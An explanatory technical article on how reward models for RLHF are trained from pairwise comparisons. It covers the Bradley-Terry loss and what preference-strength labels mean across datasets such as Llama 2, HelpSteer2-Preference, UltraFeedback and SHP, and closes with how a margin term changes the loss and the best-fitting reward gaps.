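# Preference strength, ties and both-bad pairs when reward models are trained on datasets with different label scales

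## How pairwise comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the text a user sends to a language model) and one possible response, and outputs a single number. The number should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models late in training, when a language model can already write fluent answers, to make those answers better. The overall procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

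Most reward models are built from language models. A language model's final layer turns its internal state into predictions of the next piece of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers replace that layer with a linear map from the internal state to a single number. They then train the network further until the number tracks people's preferences.

### What the score is for

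The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 32 responses per prompt for a dialogue assistant and up to 64 for summaries.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it can otherwise drift towards responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues still got summaries that were too short when the reward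 measured factual accuracy, and too wordy when it measured summary quality.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them, because it maximises average reward, and favouring a response that scores three points above its rival raises that average more than favouring one that scores half a point above.

### Why train on comparisons

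Reward models output scores but are trained on comparisons, because people are bad at scoring consistently and one labeller's 4 out of 5 can be another's 3. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the usual reason for preferring comparisons, that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. More basically, nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so preference data has to stand in for one, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

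Each example in a preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the labeller preferred (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". These terms are relative, so a chosen response may be wrong and a rejected one may be good.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of 4 responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of 9 gives 36. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, a single pass over the data made the reward model overfit (fit its training examples at the expense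 of new ones). They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A training method therefore needs a sensible way to handle the many pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

### The Bradley-Terry probability

The standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In its original form, every competitor has a positive "strength", and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of their strengths. For example, a player of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1.

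Reward models use the same rule with the logarithm of the strength as the score. Call the reward model's score for response A minus its score for response B the reward gap, written Δ. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A a 0.50 chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the gap, so a gap of −1 gives A a 0.27 chance.

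The same relation read backwards says what unit the scores are in. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap *is* the log-odds that A wins:

Δ = ln(p/(1−p)).

Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 1 means odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1.

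The gap represents how reliably people pick A. The model doesn't quite support reading it as how much better A is, though the two often go together. Suppose two responses are identical except that B has an obvious typo. Nearly everyone would pick A, so the gap should be large, even though A is only a little better. Two long essays that differ a great deal in substance may split readers evenly, so their gap should be near zero.

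### The loss

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the model's outputs fit the data. For one comparison the Bradley-Terry loss is

−log σ(Δ),

where Δ is now the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and the logarithm is natural. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the labeller actually did. Anyone who knows statistics will recognise it: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

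The table shows examples for several gaps. The last column is for a pair that many people have labelled, with 8 in 10 preferring A.

| Reward gap (A minus B) | Probability that A wins | Loss when A won | Loss when B won | Average loss when A wins 80% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |
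| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 1.01 |

Once the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has little further influence on training. A pair's pull on the score gap Δ is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.50 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at 1, and 0.05 at 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this implicit hard-example mining and describes the pull as largest for pairs with similar scores. However, the pull is larger still for pairs in the wrong order, and approaches 1 when the model is confidently wrong. This helps if the label is right, but if a labeller clicked the wrong button, the mistake gets the strongest pull in the dataset.

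In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still treats the Bradley-Terry reward model as the standard implementation and reports that no single best practice has emerged for modifying its loss.

### The best gap for a pair with many labels

Suppose many people label the same pair and A wins a fraction p of the time. The average loss is then

−p log σ(Δ) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ).

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss until the model's probability, σ(Δ), reaches the observed fraction, p, and raises it after that. The minimum is at Δ = ln(p/(1−p)). For p = 0.8 that is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is why the last column of the table is lowest there. For an even split, the minimum is at Δ = 0.

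The plain Bradley-Terry loss captures some information about preference strength when pairs are labelled repeatedly. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result that, up to a constant, the loss over a dataset is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the observed preference rate for each compared pair and the rate the model predicts. If some set of scores can reproduce every observed rate, minimising the loss finds those rates.

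Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the labellers' preference rates. Suppose A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Each pair requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the three gaps (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero, and three gaps of ln 2 add up to about 2.08. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair. A single number per response can't represent a circular preference, a limitation that Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors.

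Some experimental evidence supports the link between contested labels and small gaps. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. If response A would otherwise always win and 30% of labels are flipped, A wins 70% of the time and the best-fitting reward gap drops to 0.85, but A still ranks higher. In theory, then, noise should shrink the gaps well before it changes the ranking, and the results roughly matched this. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09, which suggests that the models trained on unflipped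 labels had been overconfident. The models were small by current standards, though the arithmetic behind the effect doesn't depend on size.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, which they surely weren't, this rate would imply that each labeller picks the favoured response about 84% of the time, and the best reward gap would be near 1.6.

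### When one response always wins

If A wins every time, then p = 1, the odds are infinite, and no finite gap minimizes the loss. The loss is 0.05 at a gap of 3, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling without reaching zero. Similarly, in sport, the estimated score of a player who beats every opponent is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that finite estimates exist if and only if, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

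Many preference datasets hold a single label per pair. Considered alone, each of these pairs is one in which the chosen response always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, and no finite gap minimizes it.

Several things stop that in practice. A sports ranking has a separate score for each player, whereas a reward model uses one network for every prompt and response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses this difference in explaining why the classical theory doesn't carry over directly. Raising the gap on one pair also changes the gaps on similar pairs, and if some of those have the opposite label, training on them reduces the gap again. Similar pairs therefore limit the gap partly as repeated labels on the same pair would. Developers also tend to stop training early; according to Lambert, the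 most common practice is a single pass over the data. Some also add a penalty on extreme scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) push the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, and report gains of more than 5% on complex preference-prediction tasks over the best earlier models of 8 billion parameters.

With one label per pair, the final size of a reward gap depends on how long training ran, what penalty the developers chose, and which other pairs were in the data, not on how much better the labeller thought the chosen response was.

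### Adding a constant changes nothing

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A reward model that scores two responses to a prompt 2 and 1 therefore makes the same prediction, and has the same loss, as one that scores them 102 and 101 or −8 and −9. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because each training pair compares responses to the same prompt. So the comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of the scale for any prompt.

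Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n, because the same candidate still scores highest. It doesn't change which language model is optimal in reinforcement learning either, because the average reward rises by the same amount whatever the language model writes. The constant does matter when someone uses the score as an absolute grade or combines scores from different reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each has its own zero for each prompt, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0. Both zero points are conventions that the comparisons don't determine, and neither makes a score of 0 mean "acceptable", which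 matters for pairs in which both responses are bad.

The gap between two scores is the log-odds that the higher-scored response is preferred, so the unit of the scale is fixed. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The zero is arbitrary because adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps unchanged.

### More in the data than the loss can use

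The loss uses only which response in a pair won. Many datasets also record a verbal grade of how much better the winner was, a separate quality score for each response, or a count of votes. Some include pairs without a winner, where the responses tied or were both judged bad. Lambert describes the most common practice as reducing all this to chosen and rejected, which discards the extra information and leaves no natural way to represent pairs without a winner. Keeping this information requires changing the loss or the labels. When the comparisons come from several datasets, it also requires deciding whether "much better" in one is equivalent to a three-point difference in another.

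## What different datasets mean by a strong preference

It is natural to read a label such as "much better" as a distance in quality. But datasets arrive at their strength labels by different routes, and the resulting phrase or number can stand for any of four things:

- the size of the quality difference, as a judge sees it
- the judge's confidence about which response is better
- agreement, meaning the share of judges who pick the same response
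- popularity, meaning how much more approval one response attracted from people who chose for themselves what to read and vote on

A judge here is a person or a language model that evaluates responses.

For most pairs the four go together. If one response is excellent and the other useless, a judge will call the difference large, feel sure of it, and find that others agree. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) assume part of this, namely that the probability of an annotator ordering two responses correctly is at least 0.5 and rises with the true difference between them. Where that assumption holds, agreement among annotators can be used as a proxy for the size of the difference.

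### Pairs that separate the four meanings

The assumption fails for the earlier pair of responses that differ only by an obvious typo, because judges feel sure of their choice and agree on it even though the difference is tiny.

Votes can also split evenly when every judge confidently reports a large difference. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's language model of that name, includes a prompt from a user who wants a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator's example answer is a polite refusal. If judges compared that refusal with a response that delivered the roast, some would think the refusal far better, and others would think it useless.

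A single judge can also see a large difference between two responses but have little confidence about which is better. If the responses give contradictory doses for a medicine, a judge without medical training may know that one is dangerously wrong but not which one. Popularity can differ from all the other measures because voters don't have to compare responses. A witty comment in a busy discussion can collect hundreds of votes from people who never scrolled down to the careful answer below it.

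This example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose each judge grades how much better the preferred response is from 1 to 3, with a plus sign if they prefer response A and a minus sign if they prefer response B. Ten judges all give the typo pair +1. For the roast pair, five give +3 and five give −3.

| | Typo pair | Roast pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, ignoring signs | 1 | 3 |
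| Share picking the more popular response | 100% | 50% |
| Average of the signed grades | +1 | 0 |

The roast pair has the larger preference, but there is more agreement on the typo pair. Averaging the signed grades mixes these two measures of strength, and here it ranks the typo pair as stronger.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that a judge picks one over the other, so only agreement among judges converts directly into a gap. The model doesn't specify how large a gap "much better" or a difference of three rating points should produce. Developers have to choose that conversion themselves, and a sensible choice depends on what the label measures.

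### Llama 2's four verbal grades

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from different versions of the model, and had to choose one. The annotator then graded the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

The top three grades describe how much better one response is than the other. The lowest grade covers both negligible differences and unsure judges, so the typo pair could get it because the difference is trivial, and the medicine pair could get it because the judge can't tell which response is right.

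Choices are more predictable when annotators grade the preference as stronger. On Meta's test data for helpfulness, the reward model trained for helpfulness picked the same response as the annotator in 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of pairs with the lowest grade, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agree with each other more often on more distinct pairs. In this data, then, stronger preferences go with higher agreement on average, as Sun and colleagues assume. However, the accuracy figures don't measure agreement directly, because they reflect the reward model's mistakes as well as disagreement among people.

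Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines, and "significantly better" may not mean the same thing in both. The safety reward model was right on 94.3% of the pairs with that label in the safety data, while the helpfulness model was right on 80.7% in its own data. Perhaps unsafe responses are easier to recognise, or annotators kept the top grade for clearer cases when judging safety.

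### HelpSteer2-Preference: grades from several annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset with three grades of preference in each direction. A label of −1 means that response 1 is slightly better, −2 that it is better and −3 that it is much better. Labels of 1, 2 and 3 mean the same for response 2. Annotators can't give a 0, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice, but they can mark both responses as invalid. Between three and five people labelled most pairs.

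The written guidelines describe which differences each grade covers. "Slightly better" covers minor differences in clarity or formatting and matters of personal preference. Annotators should use it only when the responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. If the responses are otherwise tied, annotators should pick the shorter one. "Better" applies when one response is clearly superior but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies, among other cases, when only one answer is correct or only one follows all the instructions.

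Under these rules, the grade partly reflects what kind of fault separates the responses. A wrong digit in a date and a wholly invented biography are both errors of correctness, so a correct answer could earn the top grade over either. In one published example, the prompt asks for list items marked with lower-case letters, one response uses capitals, and the other is rated "much better". The lettering error is trivial but undisputed. However, the response with capitals also makes false claims about respiration, so the lettering alone may not explain the grade.

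The next step turns several people's labels into one. For each pair, the researchers

1. found the three labels closest to each other,
2. dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks,
3. averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, reduce to −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair goes.

After this procedure, the retained labels for every training pair point in the same direction. The only labels with opposite signs that lie within two points of each other are −1 and 1. A mixture of those averages to a third of a point either way, which rounds to 0, and the researchers also excluded such pairs from training. The final grade of 1, 2 or 3 is the average strength of the retained labels, and it doesn't show how many of the original annotators disagreed on direction.

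Discarding labels can hide strong disagreement. If four annotators split two against two on the roast pair, all with the strongest grade, the pair is left out of the dataset. If a fifth annotator also chooses the strongest grade for either side, the three closest labels are identical and the pair enters the dataset as "much better", just as if all five had agreed.

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The weighting penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying labels and pairs whose labels varied widely, and 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. They take the final figure as a sign of reliable data. Much of the rise comes from the filtering,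 since removing the labels that disagree most generally raises agreement among the rest. The raw 0.489 is probably a better guide to how closely a new annotator would match an existing one.

Response order may also have affected the weakest grade. Annotators preferred response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and response 1 in 36.5%, and most of that gap came from "slightly better" labels (18.5% against 14.8%). Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, in which case some weak preferences reflect little more than reading order, or response 2 may have come from stronger models more often.

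### UltraFeedback: subtracting one score from another

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 instead of human labellers. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, it saw all four responses together, which was meant to keep its standard consistent. It also received a description of what each score means and had to write a reason for each score.

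UltraFeedback has no label for preference strength. Users of the data create one by subtracting one response's score from another's, typically after averaging each response's four aspect scores, as Cui and colleagues did for their main reward model. A published example about when to take vitamin D supplements gives a sense of what a one-point difference means. The four responses scored 3, 4, 5 and 5 on instruction-following, and GPT-4 criticized the one that scored 4 because it could have given more detail.

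An average score doesn't show which aspects lost points. Suppose response A scores 5 on all four aspects, response B scores 5 on three and 1 on truthfulness, and response C scores 4 on all four. B and C both average 4, so A leads each by one point, even though B contains a serious falsehood and C has only four small shortcomings.

The dataset also contains an overall score for each response. GPT-4 produced these scores separately, taking one response at a time, writing advice on how to improve it, and then scoring it from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore has two possible measures of strength on different scales, and they are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues describe the four aspects as scored on a ten-point scale, but Cui and colleagues' own account gives 1 to 5 for the aspects and 1 to 10 only for the overall score.

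In 2024, Cui and colleagues trained two versions of a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of UltraFeedback and other data. The version that used averaged aspect scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time across four test sets, compared with 69.9% for the version that used overall scores. Most of the difference came from one test set, of answers written with the help of web search. The researchers suggest that scoring separate aspects is more precise, or that seeing four responses together makes the judge more consistent. The two kinds of score differ in both respects, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

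A gap between two UltraFeedback scores is one judge's estimate of how much better one response is than the other. It doesn't measure agreement between judges, and a one-point gap could reflect a firm judgement or a marginal one. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other sources. GPT-4 matched an individual annotator's verdict of win, tie or loss 59.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The annotators matched one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By this test GPT-4 resembles a typical human judge, but the test covered only direction and ties, so it doesn't show whether people would find a two-point gap twice as large as a one-point gap.

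### Do rating gaps match direct comparisons?

Even with the same annotator, subtracting one response's rating from the other's could give a different preference than asking for a direct comparison. HelpSteer2 can be used to check this because its annotators first rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale and then graded their preference between the two.

Preference strength and rating gap correlate at 0.90. The match is especially close for the strongest preferences, 93.4% of which came with a rating gap of 3 or 4 points. It is looser for slight preferences, only 58.0% of which came with a gap of one point.

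When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A coarse scale would produce this, because two responses that a judge thinks deserve 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3. Rounding can also exaggerate a small difference, since responses worth 3.4 and 3.6 become 3 and 4. Equal ratings are therefore weak evidence that two responses are equally good. Another 7.4% of samples showed no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least one point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging over annotators who disagreed.

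The correlation of 0.90 may somewhat overstate how closely rating gaps match stated preferences, because the same people gave both, one straight after the other, and would have wanted to be consistent. Ratings from one group and comparisons from another would probably correlate less well. Wang and colleagues say that in early experiments, preferences derived from rating differences were worse for training Bradley-Terry models than directly stated preferences, but they give no figures.

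### SHP: votes on Reddit

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) derives its labels from Reddit votes, without asking anyone to compare two responses. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post. Reddit users can vote each comment up or down, and a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

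A higher score alone is poor evidence of a better comment, since more people see comments that are posted early. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. One line in the dataset's documentation reverses this condition, but the introduction and the recorded time differences both fit the later comment being preferred. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) also describes it that way.

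The timing condition helps establish which comment readers preferred, but it does little to measure how strongly they preferred it. SHP measures strength as the ratio of the two comments' scores, and differences in how many people saw each comment distort that ratio by an unknown amount. If half as many readers saw the later comment and it still scored twice as high, its approval per reader was about four times as high, but the recorded ratio is 2.

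The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of votes. Scores of 40 and 10 have a ratio of 4, and so do scores of 8 and 2, where 2 is the lowest score SHP allows. If three votes moved from the leading comment to the other, 8 against 2 would become a tie at 5, while 40 against 10 would become 37 against 13, which is still a clear lead.

The same ratio of scores can plausibly arise by chance or be very strong evidence that voters preferred one comment, depending on the number of votes. If we ignore downvotes, a score of 8 means seven upvotes and a score of 2 means one. If each upvote were equally likely to go to either comment, the first comment would get at least seven of the eight about once in 28 tries. For scores of 40 and 10, it would need at least 39 of 48 upvotes, which would happen about once in 130,000 tries.

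Real votes are less informative than that calculation suggests. According to Stanford's documentation, scores are public and a high score attracts more upvotes, so 48 votes aren't 48 independent opinions. Scores also don't show how much voters disagreed, because downvotes are subtracted from upvotes. A comment can score 40 with 39 upvotes and no downvotes, or with 239 upvotes and 200 downvotes.

SHP's ratio is best read as a measure of popularity within a particular forum. The documentation warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, and that people might have preferred different comments if they had voted independently, without seeing the current score. Large ratios are still useful because they mark preferences that are easier for a model to predict, so developers often filter the data by ratio.

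### Datasets that record only direction

Anthropic Helpful contains more than 100,000 human choices between responses in conversations with a language model. Cui and colleagues list it as having only rankings, so each pair shows which response won but not by how much. An unknown preference strength is different from a weak preference, but software that fills missing values with zero will treat them the same.

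The table below shows how each of the five sources would treat the typo pair and the roast pair. The entries are inferences from how each dataset was built.

| Dataset | Strength label | Typo pair | Roast pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Four verbal grades | One of the two lowest grades | Top grade, for whichever response the annotator favours |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 1 to 3 after aggregation | 1 | Dropped, or 3 if three of five annotators agree |
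| UltraFeedback | Gap between average scores | Near 0 | Depends on GPT-4's view of the refusal |
| SHP | Ratio of Reddit scores | Probably close to 1 | Depends on who reads the forum |
| Anthropic Helpful | None | Direction only | Direction only |

None of these schemes is likely to give the typo pair a large strength, but repeated labelling under the plain Bradley-Terry loss would. If 99% of judges picked the response without the typo, the best reward gap would be about 4.6, which is a very strong preference under that model. For some pairs, then, strength labels conflict with what the loss would learn from more votes, rather than just making it more precise.

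### When only the order matters

One could object that these differences don't need resolving. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's purpose is to find good responses, so it doesn't have to predict preference probabilities accurately. It is enough for the learned score to be a strictly increasing function of the true one, so that better responses always score higher. They call this order consistency and claim it is enough for methods that sample several responses and choose among them.

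Only the order of the rewards matters when choosing the best sample. Cubing the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0, 1, 8 and 27, and the same response still wins. In the early rounds of reinforcement learning for Llama 2, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the language model on it.

Strength labels may still help a reward model learn which answer is better. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when the true difference is small, so a label that reflects the size of the difference also indicates which preferences are more likely to be correct. Mistakes about large differences also do more harm than picking the slightly worse of two good answers, and Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving Llama 2's chat model.

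The objection fails when training averages rewards. Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. The language model writes four responses to a prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

Take the second-best response in the example. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, it has a 2, and the other three average 1.33. It is above the average, so training makes it more likely. With the cubed scores it has an 8, but the other three now average 9.33, so training makes it less likely. The ranking is identical in both cases, and the language model gets opposite instructions about the same response. (This leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Wang and colleagues also applied.)

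Without that penalty, the order of the rewards would be enough, because a perfectly trained model would maximise average reward by writing the top-scoring response to a prompt every time. With the penalty, the size of the reward gaps also matters. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the model should choose the better of the two 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

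Averaging counts a three-point gap three times as much as a one-point gap. That makes sense if gaps represent how much better one response is, but it is harder to justify if they represent agreement among judges. A typo that 99% of judges mark down produces a gap of about 4.6, while a substantive improvement that 73% of judges prefer produces a gap of 1. A language model trained on those rewards gains more reward from removing one typo than from making four such improvements.

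## Preference strength as a margin in the loss

The simplest way to use a strength label is to convert it into a number, the margin, and subtract that number from the reward gap before computing the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss −log σ(Δ) then becomes

−log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is the margin. Stronger preferences get larger margins. For example, a developer could set m to 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". Setting m to 0 gives back the ordinary loss. The margin plays a part only in training, and the finished reward model scores a single response as any other reward model does.

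### How a margin changes a pair's pull

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). For a pair with reward gap Δ and margin m, z = Δ − m, so gradient descent pushes the gap wider with strength σ(m − Δ).

| Reward gap | Pull with m = 0 | Pull with m = 1 | Pull with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
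| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

When the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by 2, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of only 0.12. Adding a margin of 3 raises it to 0.73, which is more than the 0.5 that the ordinary loss gives a pair with no gap.

A margin increases the gradient mostly on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When the chosen response's reward is 1 below the rejected response's, a margin of 3 increases the gradient by about a third. When it is 5 above, the same margin makes the gradient about 18 times as large, and this factor approaches e³, or about 20, as the gap between the rewards grows. Multiplying the loss by a weight scales the gradient by the same factor at every gap, and this did better than a margin in the HelpSteer2 experiments.

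### Why a margin isn't a minimum gap

With the logistic loss, the pull to widen the gap Δ between the two scores weakens smoothly as the gap grows, and it is 0.50 when the gap equals the margin m. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the margin as a way "to ensure a minimum gap", a common misreading that probably comes from other losses that do have a target. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), pulls at full strength until the gap reaches m and then stops. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) mentions one alignment method that uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin and another that fits the gap to a fixed number.

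If one response always wins, the reward gap grows without limit during training, with or without a margin. The margin affects how large the gap is when training stops. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap falls to 0.05 at a gap of 2.94 without a margin and at 5.94 with a margin of 3. If training stops at the same gradient size in both cases, the gap is exactly 3 larger with the margin.

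A finite best gap exists when people disagree about the pair. Suppose A wins a fraction p of the labels, and every label carries the same margin m, whichever response it favours. A label for B contributes −log σ(−Δ − m), because the gap from B's side is −Δ. The average loss is therefore

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ − m).

Labels for A pull the gap up with total strength p σ(m − Δ), and labels for B pull it down with strength (1−p) σ(m + Δ). The loss is lowest where the two are equal:

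p σ(m − Δ) = (1−p) σ(m + Δ).

Writing x for e^Δ and a for e^(−m) turns this into a quadratic equation,

(1−p) a x² − (2p−1) x − p a = 0,

and its positive root is

x = [2p − 1 + √((2p−1)² + 4p(1−p)a²)] / [2(1−p)a].

When p is 0.8 and there is no margin, x is 4 and the best gap is ln 4, or 1.39, as before. With a margin of 1, x is 8.62 and the best gap is 2.15. With a margin of 3, x is 60.3 and the best gap is 4.10.

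| Share of labels won by A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the 60% row, the best gap is smaller than the margin in both cases, so the margin doesn't guarantee a minimum gap even when training runs to completion. The gap exceeds m only if more than about 64% of labels agree when m is 1, or about 67% when m is 3.

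With a margin, the score gap also no longer equals the log-odds that A is preferred. A gap of 4.10, read as log-odds, means that A should win 98% of the time, but the labels behind it favoured A only 80% of the time. The probabilities in the two terms of the loss no longer add up to 1, and some models of ties treat the missing share as the chance of a tie. Rescaling the scores can't correct every pair, because a margin of 3 multiplies the gap that minimises the loss by nearly 6 in the 60% row and by 2 in the 95% row.

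Annotators may give the same pair different grades. When the votes split evenly, the reward gap that minimises the loss is half the difference between the two sides' margins. If five people call A much better (m = 3) and five call B slightly better (m = 1), the best gap is 1 in A's favour, which seems a sensible use of the grades. But when one side has a clear majority, the minority's grades have little effect. If eight people call A slightly better and two call B much better, the best gap is 2.11 in A's favour. It would have been 2.15 if those two had also said "slightly better". When A is ahead, the gradient from each label for B is already close to its maximum, so a larger margin can't add much.

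### Llama 2's test of two margin sizes

According to Lambert, the margin loss for reward models comes from Llama 2. Meta set the margin from the annotator's four-level grade. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues used the helpfulness reward model to compare two sets of margins against no margin. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives percentage accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test data.

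| Grade of the test pair | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The largest gain, 1.6 points, is on the "significantly better" pairs. The large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs, which Touvron and colleagues see as a real drawback of a larger margin.

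A difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence for that. Meta collected 14 batches of annotations and held out 1,000 pairs from each. If all of those were helpfulness pairs, the test set had about 14,000, and the sampling error on each average is around 0.4 points. Comparing models on the same pairs makes the differences somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, but the results have no error bars and don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. The gain on pairs with the strongest preferences is more believable because it appears with both sets of margins.

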